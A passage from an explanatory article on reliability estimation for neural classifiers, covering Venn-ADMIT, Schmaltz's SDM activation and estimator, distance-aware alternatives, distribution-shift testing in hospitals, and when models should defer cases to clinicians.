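A group at 0.89 can still pass with 1,000 cases, but it falls short by only one point. Schmaltz and Rasooly partly avoid very small groups in the conformal step by putting every label in the set if any class has fewer than 1,000 cases in the band, or 100 for the grammar task. The problem is therefore probably minor in the protein results and more relevant to the grammar results and to hospitals with little data.

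A confidence bound would be a more direct fix. The hospital would check whether the calibration cases rule out a true accuracy below 0.9 at 95% confidence, instead of whether the lower Venn probability is at least 0.9. With 38 of 40 cases correct, the lower bound is about 0.85, so the group would fail. All 40 would have to be correct to pass. A group with a true accuracy of 0.85 would then pass less than 0.2% of the time, but a group with a true accuracy of 0.95 would pass only 13% of the time. With 400 cases, about 371 would have to be correct, and a group with a true accuracy of 0.95 would pass 98% of the time.

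Duchi gives a related guarantee for prediction sets in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. He shows that split conformal methods come close to the desired coverage with high probability for the particular calibration set used, not just on average over possible calibration sets.

Even a 95% bound can fail if a hospital applies it many times, because about one in twenty groups just below 0.9 would pass. Venn-ADMIT centres a band on each new case, which creates very many overlapping groups. Fixed distance bands would give the hospital a known number of groups, so it could tighten each group's bound to account for that number.

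No bound helps if accuracy within a group changes. If a new hospital sends twice as many unfamiliar patients, more patients will have a low q and the method will decline more often, but the answers it admits should stay as accurate as before. But if predictions for patients with q = 25 are right 96% of the time at the old hospital and 85% at the new one, the drop can't be detected from the old hospital's calibration cases. The extra weight may exclude some of these patients because they match their group poorly. Schmaltz and Rasooly argue that this weight preserves the guarantee because it can only reduce the number of admitted cases, but admitting fewer cases does not necessarily make the admitted answers more accurate.

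### All three properties in one task

Schmaltz and Rasooly combined all three properties in their 2022 workshop paper and chose a harder task than the grammar test above. The network had learned only from labels on whole texts, which Schmaltz calls the zero-shot setting, but they still required a high confidence level.

In Schmaltz's earlier test with sentence labels and added news text, only about 22% of the words his network flagged were real errors. Raising that share to 90% is demanding because it means rejecting most flags while keeping the correct ones.

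The three properties also interact because they depend on the same stored cases. A reader can inspect the neighbours behind an agreement count and see where the count stopped. If someone adds correctly labelled news sentences to the support set, news words will have closer neighbours and probably higher agreement counts, so the method might answer more often without retraining. But if the calibration set contains only essays, the reliability estimates for those counts will still be based on essays.

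Coarse labels make the agreement count harder to interpret. In Schmaltz's earlier version of this task, each stored word carried its sentence's label, so a correct word in a sentence with an error counted as an error. The network may classify that word correctly and still disagree with its stored label. Someone also has to label individual words in at least the calibration set, because sentence labels are not enough to establish that 90% of the admitted words are classified correctly.

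### How much data a hospital would need

None of these tests used patient data. The protein test is the closest to medicine, but it had about 560,000 labelled amino acids for fitting and calibration, far more examples than most hospitals could collect for one diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled scans for calibration, and 2% of them show a certain disease. Each half of the calibration set then has 100 diseased patients, spread over different agreement counts and distances. No band would reach the 1,000-case minimum, or even the 100-case minimum unless all 100 patients were in it. Every prediction set would therefore contain both "disease" and "no disease", so the method would never give a definite result, even for obviously healthy patients. A lower minimum would allow definite results, but they would be based on groups small enough for the luck described above to affect them.

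Schmaltz and Rasooly suggest dividing the groups further by known patient attributes, but each division makes the groups smaller. Repeat scans of the same patients may not help much either. If the model is usually either right about all of a patient's scans or wrong about all of them, the hospital learns little more from forty scans of eight patients than from one scan of each.

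## Building similarity and distance into the output probability

Venn-ADMIT first computes a probability, then uses the agreement count and the distance to the training data to decide whether to accept the answer. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) puts both quantities into the formula for the probability itself. Its SDM activation replaces the softmax at the end of a network. The paper appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (Schmaltz, 2026), a peer-reviewed companion to the field's main conference.

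### The formula

The activation turns the class scores z into probabilities as follows:

$$\text{SDM}(z)_i = \frac{(2+q)^{d\,z_i}}{\sum_{c}(2+q)^{d\,z_c}}$$

Similarity is the agreement count q, which is no longer capped at 25. Magnitude is the size of the scores. Distance is represented by d, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the distance to the training data grows.

To find d, the method takes the calibration cases of each class, leaving out those with q = 0, and computes the share that lie farther from the training data than the new case does. The lowest of these shares is d. If 70% of the pneumonia patients and 40% of the healthy ones lie farther away than the new patient, d is 0.4. An exact copy of a training case has d = 1. A patient farther away than every calibration case of at least one class has d = 0.

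Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0.

| Function | q | d | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | – | 0.88 |
| SDM | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| SDM | 23 | 1 | 0.998 |
| SDM | 23 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| SDM | Any | 0 | 0.50 |

SDM is equivalent to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each case, T = 1/(d ln(2 + q)). T is 1.44 in the second row of the table and 0.31 in the third. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes, so q and d change the confidence but never the predicted label.

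Values of d near 1 are rare, because even patients from the same population as the calibration set have values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. SDM is more confident than softmax only when q is at least 6 at d = 0.5, or at least 53 at d = 0.25.

Very large scores can still produce too much confidence. With q = 0 and d = 0.4, a gap of 16 between two scores gives a probability of 98.8%, although the nearest training case does not support the prediction. Schmaltz (2025) acknowledges in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* that this can happen on unusual data, so he doesn't use the output probability directly as the final estimate of reliability.

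### Training the layer on a frozen network

In the main experiments, Schmaltz added the SDM layer to two frozen language models, Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion weights and Mixtral 8x7B with 47 billion. Each model read a text and a yes-or-no question about it. The layer's input combines the model's internal numbers at the last position with their average over all positions, for a total of 6,144 numbers for Phi and 8,192 for Mixtral. A set of weights turns these into an exemplar vector of 1,000 numbers, and a final linear layer computes the class scores from it. The added layers have about six million weights for Phi and about eight million for Mixtral.

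The first pass through the training data uses an ordinary softmax. After each pass, the method recomputes the exemplar vectors, finds each training case's neighbours (excluding the case itself) and updates its q and d. It keeps q and d fixed during the next pass, so training doesn't have to calculate how changing a weight would affect them through the neighbour search.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, with 2 + q as the base of the logarithm. Its slope with respect to a class score is

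$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = d\,(p_i - y_i)$$

where p is the SDM probability and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The base cancels out, but d remains. A training case that lies far from all the others therefore has little effect on the weights, which limits the influence of outliers but may also make it harder to learn a rare presentation of a disease.

Schmaltz repeats the whole training ten times, each with up to 200 passes and a different split of the data between the training and calibration sets. The first report on SDM, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025), keeps the version with the highest median q on the calibration cases, averaged over the classes.

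### Finding the reliable region

The SDM estimator uses the trained layer to decide which predictions to admit. It first lowers q for predictions with a low probability:

$$q' = \min\bigl(q,\ (2+q)^{\text{SDM}(z)_{\hat y}}\bigr)$$

where ŷ is the predicted class. With q = 23, a probability of 0.96 gives q′ = 22.1, and a probability of 0.5 gives q′ = 5. If q is 0, q′ is also 0.

The estimator then searches the calibration set for the lowest value of q′ above which the probabilities meet the target in every class. For a 95% target, it computes a threshold for each class that about 95% of that class's cases reach with the probability of their true label. The search stops once every threshold is at least 0.95. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

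| Lowest q′ allowed | Threshold for "ill" | Threshold for "healthy" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.88 | Continue |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Continue |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Stop |

The estimator would then admit a new patient's prediction of "ill" only if q′ is at least 60 and the probability of "ill" is at least 0.96. If no value of q′ works, it admits nothing.

In Schmaltz's experiments, the minimum q′ was 52 for Phi and 63 for Mixtral on film reviews. For a diagnosis with 30 stored cases, q could not exceed 30, so a minimum of 52 would rule out every prediction of that diagnosis.

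Wrong labels in the calibration set can also prevent the estimator from finding a region. Suppose 8% of the calibration patients recorded as having a disease do not have it, which could easily happen with labels taken from billing codes, and the model confidently and correctly classifies them as healthy. At a 95% target, the threshold for the disease would then be close to zero, however high the minimum q′.

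### What follows from theory and what rests on assumptions

On the calibration cases, the accuracy for each true class follows from how the method sets the thresholds. If 100 ill patients reach the minimum q′, at least 95 of them also reach the threshold for "ill", so the estimator admits those with the right label and at most five others with the wrong one.

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction extends this result, on average, to new patients if they are exchangeable with calibration patients of the same class and the minimum q′ is fixed in advance. The second condition does not strictly hold, because the search takes the first value that passes, and a value can pass by luck. The first report also uses the calibration cases to choose among training passes, which makes them a less independent test. Both problems should be small with thousands of calibration cases.

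Schmaltz also aims for 95% of the predictions of each class to be correct. When one class is rare, accuracy within each true class does not ensure this, a limitation shared by class-conditional prediction sets. He balances the classes in the data he uses to train and calibrate the layer. A hospital screening for a rare disease could do the same, but the disease would still be rare among its new patients.

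This kind of shortfall occurred in a later experiment, where the estimator judged whether Phi had put a sentence's words in the right order. Among admitted cases, the estimator correctly judged 96% of the wrong answers and 100% of the right ones. But when it judged an answer to be right, it was correct only 86% of the time, below the target of at least 95%. It made only about 35 such judgements, and about five were wrong.

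For small calibration sets, Schmaltz proposes subtracting a margin from d:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\hat n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here α is the target accuracy. For each class, the method counts the calibration cases whose q′ is no higher than the new case's, and n̂ is the smallest of these counts. The margin comes from a known inequality about how far an observed distribution can differ from the true one, but using n̂ in it relies on the stated assumption that a higher q′ means more usable data.

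With n̂ = 100 and α = 0.95, the margin is 0.14. In the earlier example with q = 23 and d = 0.5, the margin lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.91. Schmaltz recommends the correction for applications but left it out of the main experiments, where he considers this source of error negligible.

In experiments, the estimator was robust to distribution shift, but there is no general proof of this. Like Venn-ADMIT, it can reject unfamiliar patients but can't detect that patients with the same vectors now have a different disease. Schmaltz says handling such changes requires outside information.

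### Results on reviews, messages and factual statements

Schmaltz tested a 95% target on two tasks. The first was judging whether film reviews were positive, with Twitter messages as the shifted test set. The second was judging whether short statements were true. For this task, he trained and calibrated on about 6,000 statements made from templates, but tested on 245 statements that a language model wrote and people checked.

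For Phi, the table shows the accuracy of admitted predictions and the share of predictions admitted. All the methods add small trained layers to the same frozen model. The Bayesian last layer, a recent method for estimating epistemic uncertainty, uses a distribution of plausible weights in its final layer.

| Method | Film reviews | Twitter messages | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, at least 0.95 | 0.99 / 84% | 0.85 / 9% | 0.87 / 41% |
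| Temperature scaling, at least 0.95 | 0.99 / 83% | 0.87 / 7% | 0.88 / 36% |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.98 / 90% | 0.68 / 32% | 0.79 / 52% |
| Bayesian last layer, at least 0.95 | 0.99 / 82% | 0.94 / 7% | 0.88 / 38% |
| SDM estimator | 0.99 / 68% | 1.00 / 1% | 1.00 / 12% |

On film reviews, all five methods met the target, and the SDM estimator admitted the fewest reviews. On the shifted data, only the SDM estimator met the target. The other methods did especially badly on false statements, correctly classifying only 26% to 40% of those they admitted, so someone relying on them would have accepted many false claims with high confidence.

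The 12% that the SDM estimator admitted consists of about 29 true statements, all classified correctly. It admitted no false statements, so the user never received a verdict of "false". The sample is also too small to confirm the target, since 29 correct answers out of 29 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%.

The estimator was highly accurate on Twitter messages, but it answered only about one in 100. Without filtering, the SDM layer was right on about 88% of the messages, so the estimator withheld some 87 correct answers for every 100 messages. Training with SDM still seems to have helped under this shift, because the ordinary layer was right on only 59% without filtering. For Mixtral, the figures were 77% with SDM and 70% without it.

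A simpler rule, accepting every prediction with an SDM probability of at least 0.95, did nearly as well as the full estimator. It accepted 81% of film reviews and 2% of Twitter messages, with an accuracy of 0.99 on both. The full estimator's search for a reliable region therefore added little accuracy on these test sets, but it is meant to protect each class separately, which matters more when the model is weaker on one class.

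The results for Mixtral are less clear. On Twitter messages, the Bayesian last layer admitted about 12% with an accuracy of 0.96, while the SDM estimator admitted about 2% with an accuracy of 0.95. However, the Bayesian layer was right on only 79% of the messages it predicted were negative. On factual statements, the SDM estimator found no reliable region at the 95% target and rejected everything. At a 94% target, it admitted 19% with an accuracy of 0.96, but only about eight of its ten predictions of "false" were right.

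Schmaltz also shuffled the words of the film reviews. Phi's own yes-or-no probabilities were badly overconfident on this text: 95% of predictions were admitted, with an accuracy of 0.60. The SDM estimator rejected almost all the reviews. Softmax on the ordinary trained layer admitted a quarter of them and also met the target accuracy in both classes, with an overall accuracy of 0.97. Rejecting nearly all scrambled text is a sensible precaution, but it wasn't needed to reach the target accuracy.

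As with Venn-ADMIT, it would be fairer to compare the methods when they admit the same share of inputs. Raising the softmax cut-off until it also admitted 1% of the Twitter messages might close much of the gap in accuracy.

### What a user can inspect and change

A clinician could still look up the neighbours behind q and the calibration cases that the estimator treats as comparable. The stored vectors must be available whenever the model runs, which Schmaltz considers practical because the search takes about as much computation as ordinary document retrieval.

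Editing the stored cases has less effect here than in the nearest-neighbour formula. Adding or relabelling a case can change q and d, and so the confidence, but the weights alone determine the predicted label. If a reviewer corrects the label of a patient's nearest stored case and the new label contradicts the prediction, q falls to 0 and the estimator gives no answer, but it can't switch to the corrected label.

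Schmaltz suggests storing cases with a label that the model has no class for, much as he proposed storing unlabelled cases in his grammar work. The model can never predict that label, so a new case that matches one of these stored cases gets a lower q. This might be a useful safeguard against a new disease, but he has not compared it with adding a class for the unfamiliar cases.

### Extending SDM to language models

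In October 2025, Schmaltz posted a paper on "SDM language models". Its original abstract describes using the SDM layer to modify the loss used to train a language model to predict the next word. The aim was for more of the model's answers to fall in the region where the estimator can verify them.

Schmaltz has since renamed the paper and reduced its scope. The current version, *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, uses the ordinary next-word loss and tests one small task, putting the last three words of a sentence in the right order. For example, the model has to complete "Neat plans" with "fail without luck." and not "without fail luck." He trained Phi and Gemma-4-E2B, a model with 5.1 billion weights, on 5,000 such problems.

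One version of each model was trained only on correct sentences. The other was also trained on wrong sentences, each followed by a "not correct" marker, and learned to produce the marker but not the wrong sentence. The SDM estimator then evaluated the models' new answers at a 99% target. The figures below are for 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the first of two training runs.

| Model | Correct sentences | Answers the estimator admitted |
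|---|---|---|
| Phi, no extra training | 27% | 0% |
| Phi, correct sentences only | 92% | 0.04% |
| Phi, correct and wrong sentences | 93% | 9% |
| Gemma, no extra training | 0.2% | 63% |
| Gemma, correct sentences only | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma, correct and wrong sentences | 94% | 5% |

Admission rates are useful only alongside answer quality. The estimator admitted 63% of the untrained Gemma's answers because it could classify them as wrong with high confidence. For the trained models, learning from wrong sentences raised the share of verified answers without consistently making the models' own sentences worse. Even so, the estimator could not verify more than nine in ten answers from models that were nearly always right.

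When the models judged their own answers by producing a marker, Phi's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was only 70%. The estimator was at least 99% accurate on the answers it admitted for the Wikipedia sentences. On a second set of 720 sentences, accuracy in one Phi run was 94% because of one or two wrong answers per estimator that Schmaltz considers arguably acceptable. On sentences of 60 words, all longer than most training sentences, the estimator admitted less than 0.3% of the trained models' answers.

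Schmaltz himself calls this a small-scale study. He concludes that an SDM estimator doesn't strictly require special training of the language model, and he would usually try collecting more cases for the estimator first. That helps a hospital that cannot retrain its model, but the more ambitious idea of changing how a language model learns has little evidence to support it.

### Closed models

For a closed commercial model, Schmaltz suggests giving the estimator the internal numbers of an open model that reads both the question and the closed model's answer. The estimator then compares the answer with earlier answers that people have marked right or wrong, to estimate whether the closed model followed its instructions. Another option, from the first report, is to build the estimator's input from whatever probabilities the closed model returns.

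In May 2026, Schmaltz presented open-source software for this purpose in *Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following*. According to Reexpress, his company, the supplied estimator combines GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with a smaller Granite model that runs on the user's own computer. Reexpress intends the tool for software development and data science, and advertises it as the first reliable and statistically robust second opinion from AI, a claim that goes well beyond the published experiments.

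A hospital using this arrangement would have to send patient text to two outside companies, unless it built an estimator from open models alone. If either company replaced its model, the new outputs would no longer be comparable with the stored ones, and the hospital would have to reprocess all its labelled cases.

### How far the claims have been checked

In the first report, from February 2025, Schmaltz presents SDM as a way to address "the neural network robustness problem" and calls its uncertainty estimates "remarkably robust" to distribution shift. He also reports using it to find labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a carefully checked set of test questions for language models. The activation formula has not changed, but Schmaltz says on his website that simpler versions have superseded the first report's estimators and its design for language models. The later paper is also more cautious,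 calling the estimators "relatively robust" to certain shifts and stating that no method can stay calibrated under all possible shifts.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication, and no one appears to have tested SDM on patient data. Schmaltz is the only author of the SDM papers and founded the company that develops software based on them, which is a reason to want outside checks. The public code makes these possible. The strongest evidence for SDM so far is that it rejected unfamiliar text for which other methods produced overconfident predictions. Whether it would accept its predictions for enough patients to be useful in a hospital is unknown.

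### Other distance-aware methods

Several older methods use distance without the SDM formula. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average of a class, relative to how much the training cases vary in each direction:

$$D_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

Here h is the case's vector, μ<sub>c</sub> is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The Euclidean distance used in SDM counts it as 5 in both.

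A hospital can compute this score from the averages and the matrix without keeping patient records, but then it has no similar patient to show the clinician. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, the matrix also has about half a million distinct entries, too many to estimate from a few hundred patients without simplifying assumptions.

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) compares SATMD, a recent version of this approach, with the paper's own method, SIVR, on general questions, mathematics and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. SATMD applies Mahalanobis distances to the individual words or word parts of an answer, and the paper combines it with the answer's probability. SIVR learns from how a language model's internal numbers disperse. For one of the language models tested, the combination of SATMD and probability did worse overall than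 SIVR. Exam questions are closer to medicine than film reviews are, but results on them are still little evidence of reliability on hospital records.

Trust scores are closer to the agreement count because they use individual training cases. The score is the distance to the nearest case of any other class divided by the distance to the nearest case of the predicted class. If the nearest pneumonia patient is at distance 2 and the nearest patient without pneumonia is at distance 6, a prediction of pneumonia has a trust score of 3. Distances of 200 and 600 give the same score, so the ratio can't show that a patient is unlike everyone in the training set. SDM would give such a patient a d of 0 if no calibration case was that far away.

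SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) changes the network itself. It limits the weights in each layer so that meaningfully different inputs remain apart inside the network. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. SDM and the nearest-neighbour formula cannot recover a difference that the frozen network has already discarded, and when that happens, q and d may both be high for the wrong diagnosis. SNGP addresses this weakness, but it requires training or fine-tuning the network, so a hospital cannot simply add it to a finished model.

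Schmaltz's main experiments don't compare SDM with any of these three methods. Mahalanobis distances and trust scores would be easy to add, since both can use the vectors that the SDM layer already produces. If every method admitted the same share of cases, the comparison would show whether the SDM formula uses those vectors better than simpler scores do.

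## Testing on new patients and deciding when to defer

Before a hospital uses any of these reliability estimates, it needs to know whether they hold for its own future patients and who will handle the cases the model defers.

### The order of tests

The first step is to divide the data by patient rather than by scan or note, so that no calibration or test patient appears in the training or support sets. Otherwise a calibration case may match another scan of the same patient, making the system look more reliable than it will be for a new patient. Ideally, support patients should also be separate from training patients, because the network can overfit to the patients it was trained on.

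The next tests use later patients from the same hospital, then patients from another hospital. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues ran both tests on COMPOSER, a sepsis warning model, in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). For the first, they trained the model on patients admitted up to March 2019 and tested it on those admitted from August 2019. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* concludes that testing on a random split of one image collection overestimates performance in use.

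It makes sense to run the system unchanged at the second hospital first, to see whether distances and agreement counts reveal the new setting. The hospital can then add local cases to the support set, recalibrate, and test again on different local patients to see how much the update helps. Someone should also read a sample of the matched cases, since two notes may match because they share a template.

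The system can then run silently, processing live data without showing clinicians its output. A silent run exposes problems that don't appear in stored records, such as a blood result that arrives hours after the prediction is due. It also gives a realistic count of deferrals per shift. Because clinicians don't see the predictions, the model can't influence the diagnoses from this period. Once clinicians do see them, a correct alarm may lead to early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, which makes the alarm look false.

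Monitoring a model after launch requires labels for the cases it answers as well as those it defers. A hospital could have clinicians recheck a random 200 answers a month. They would find about 8 errors if the model were 96% accurate and about 20 if it were 90% accurate, so a drop of that size would be hard to miss. The share of deferred cases is available sooner, and Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that weekly or monthly rates of "indeterminate" cases could trigger a planned update.

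### What can change, and what would reveal it

Kompa and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from label shift. In covariate shift, the patients' features change, but the same features still imply the same chance of disease. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but ill and healthy patients each look as they did before. A change in coding practice is neither, because the same note now receives a different label.

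| Change | Example | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | A clinic for adults starts treating children | Longer distances to training, lower agreement counts, more deferrals |
| Prevalence | A model built on referred patients moves to screening | The share of positive predictions changes, but few patients look unfamiliar |
| Equipment | The hospital replaces a scanner | Distances jump on one date or for one device |
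| Coding practice | Coders start recording a condition under another code | New labels disagree with predictions, while distances and scores stay the same |

Distance-based methods are weakest against changes in prevalence and coding, because each new patient may closely resemble earlier ones. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it detects 80% of ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, so it clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, the results are:

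| Prevalence | Ill patients | Correct positives | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The test is equally good in both settings, but a positive result is much less likely to be correct in the second. The same happens within a group of closely matched patients. If positive predictions with full agreement were right 96% of the time at 20% prevalence, they would be right only about 83% of the time at 5%. A rule that accepts such predictions because they met a 90% target at 20% prevalence would still accept them at 5%.

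The share of positive results, however, falls from 24% to 13.5%. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the hospital can estimate the new prevalence from that share without new labels: (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. In practice, these rates may change because screening finds milder disease that is harder to detect. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI confidence on brain MRI, notes that deferral decisions based on predicted probabilities also shift with the class balance.

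### How uncertainty estimates hold up in medical data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues extensively benchmarked uncertainty methods under distribution shift. Kompa and colleagues describe the estimates from ensembles and dropout on unfamiliar data as good, but report that variational methods, which approximate a distribution over the network's weights, gave good estimates only on simple datasets. The best-known cautionary example in medicine from that period is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. In 2021, an outside evaluation in Michigan found an AUC of only 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the COMPOSER study, the AUC of Epic's alert was 0.889 in one hospital's intensive care unit. The two studies counted alarms differently, but the gap is another reason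 for a hospital to test a model on its own patients.

Studies from 2026 show that the problem remains. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* built prediction sets for eye photographs with a 90% coverage target. With one of its two networks, coverage was 90.5% to 94.0% on held-out images from the same collection, but fell to between 65.7% and 76.6% on an outside collection, depending on the method. The other network's coverage fell less but also missed the target.

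*How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* compared three large pretrained models on the same disease and found temperature scaling no more robust. After scaling, the expected calibration error was 1.4% to 2.2% on the development data but 8.6% to 14.9% on outside data, where scaling hardly improved it. The model with the lowest calibration error on outside data gave many images a probability close to 50% and was right about half the time on those images. Such probabilities do little to help choose which patients to defer.

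In *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, a study of muscle signals, the estimates failed in the opposite direction, with the model almost maximally uncertain about everyone in an outside dataset. Answering only the more certain half of the cases raised accuracy by just 2.6 percentage points. The study classified hand gestures rather than disease, but a hospital could face the same problem if all its patients differed from the training data.

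A model can sometimes still rank cases well when its probabilities are no longer accurate. In the endoscopy study, deferring the cases on which an ensemble was most uncertain still improved performance on the rest under shift, although the study used image resolution as a proxy for a real shift. COMPOSER's AUC in intensive care was 0.953 at the hospital where it was trained and 0.925 at the second hospital.

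COMPOSER compares each patient's vector with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients and calls the patient indeterminate if the vector resembles neither group. At the second hospital's intensive care unit, it gave 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary network, but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Unless the two figures are based on different counts of alarms, COMPOSER must also have given far fewer correct alarms.

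Deferring uncertain cases cannot make up for a model that fails altogether. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested seven methods for detecting the eye disease glaucoma in photographs. On images from a camera not represented in the training data, none of the models classified well enough for deferral to be worth testing.

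### The case for abstaining

Kompa and colleagues start from the fact that doctors ask a colleague when they see an unusual case. They found that four of the most widely cited medical machine learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. An uncertain model could prompt a doctor to order another blood test, or flag a patient whose organs are mirrored and whose MRI therefore looks unlike the training scans. The hospital could still display the prediction, because abstaining is meant to draw a person's attention to the case.

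If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of α, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below α, and abstain otherwise. With α = 0.1, it must be more than 90% confident to answer.

Medical errors usually differ in how much harm they do, and this changes the rule for deferring. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5. For a patient with probability p of disease, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 20p, which is below 0.5 only if p is under 2.5%. Answering "ill" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 only if p is over 50%. The model should defer for every patient in between, including one with a 10% risk of disease, even though it is 90% confident that this patient is healthy.

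All of this depends on p being roughly right. Kompa and colleagues reasonably say that a properly calibrated model should report high uncertainty when values lie outside the range of its training data. But the retinopathy results show that calibration on familiar patients doesn't ensure this.

### Choosing a threshold

A hospital can raise the confidence required for a model to answer a case and plot the model's accuracy against the share of cases it answers. The table shows three points on such a curve for an invented test set of 100 ill and 900 healthy patients.

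| Confidence required | Patients answered | Accuracy | Ill patients answered | Ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 91% | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| 80% | 800 | 96% | 60 | 12 | 20 |
| 95% | 600 | 98% | 25 | 8 | 4 |

Overall accuracy rises at each step, but accuracy on ill patients rises from 70% to 80% and then falls to 68%. At the strictest threshold, the model answers mostly for patients who are obviously healthy. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, so it should draw a separate curve for each class.

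The table also gives the workload. If a clinician needs five minutes per case, the 80% threshold means 200 readings, or about 17 hours, compared with 83 hours for reading all 1,000. The 95% threshold doubles the reading time to about 33 hours. If the clinician gets all the additional cases right, this prevents 4 more missed diagnoses and 16 more false alarms, or one error per 50 minutes of additional reading. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the disease and on which clinicians are available.

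In Wundram and Baumgartner's study, deferring more images raised accuracy on the rest for plain softmax scores and two Bayesian methods, but lowered it for Monte Carlo dropout. One method trained to decide when to defer mainly deferred images of eyes with glaucoma, regardless of how well it classified them. For the uncertainty-based methods, a tiny change in the threshold could make the share of deferred cases jump, sometimes to 100%. A hospital should therefore check how that share changes near its chosen threshold.

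*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends freezing the threshold only after testing it on outside data, with results broken down by relevant groups. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of research on Alzheimer's disease, warns against assuming that one threshold suits every setting. If the hospital uses the outside data to adjust the threshold, it needs other patients for the final test.

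### Who gets deferred

Methods that rely on stored cases tend to defer patients from groups with few of them, because these patients' nearest neighbours are farther away and a mismatch soon ends the agreement count. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients in the table are children, and at the 80% threshold the model answers for 755 of the 900 adults but only 45 of the children. It defers 16% of adults and 55% of children. If deferred patients wait two days longer for a result, children are more than three times as likely as adults to face that delay.

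The error rate for the children is also hard to estimate from only 45 answers. If 4 are wrong, the observed rate is 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Lowering the threshold for children would equalise the shares but give them less reliable answers. Collecting more cases from children is a better solution, if the network can represent them well.

Deferring more often for one group can also be appropriate. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* that their system, CoDoC, deferred more mammograms from women over 70, although it never received the women's ages. The diagnostic model gave these women more false alarms than radiologists did, and deferral removed much of the difference. A hospital therefore has to compare accuracy and waiting times across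 groups, as well as deferral rates.

### Deferral studies

CoDoC decides whether to defer by comparing the model's accuracy with the clinicians', rather than by the model's uncertainty alone. It takes only the confidence score from a finished diagnostic model and uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score. At a score where the model is right 70% of the time, CoDoC defers if clinicians are right 80% of the time but keeps the model's answer if they are right only 60% of the time. CoDoC smooths the estimates across nearby scores, which matters when there are few past cases.

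Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. Letting CoDoC decide when to defer to that process would have cut the number of women called back from 48 to 41 per 1,000 while finding the same number of cancers. Readings would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

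In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on only three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible deferral rule directly to the test data. This unfair advantage should have produced the best possible result, but the rule hardly improved on the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own data before it sets up a deferral system.

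RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that used the model's uncertainty to decide which exams to leave to radiologists. Using 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women, Verboom and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the women and tested on the other half. The AI alone would have handled 38% of exams, with almost the same rates of recall (23.6 compared with 23.9 per 1,000) and cancer detection (6.6 compared with 6.7 per 1,000). Its AUC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. About one in five recalls would have happened without a radiologist seeing the images, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

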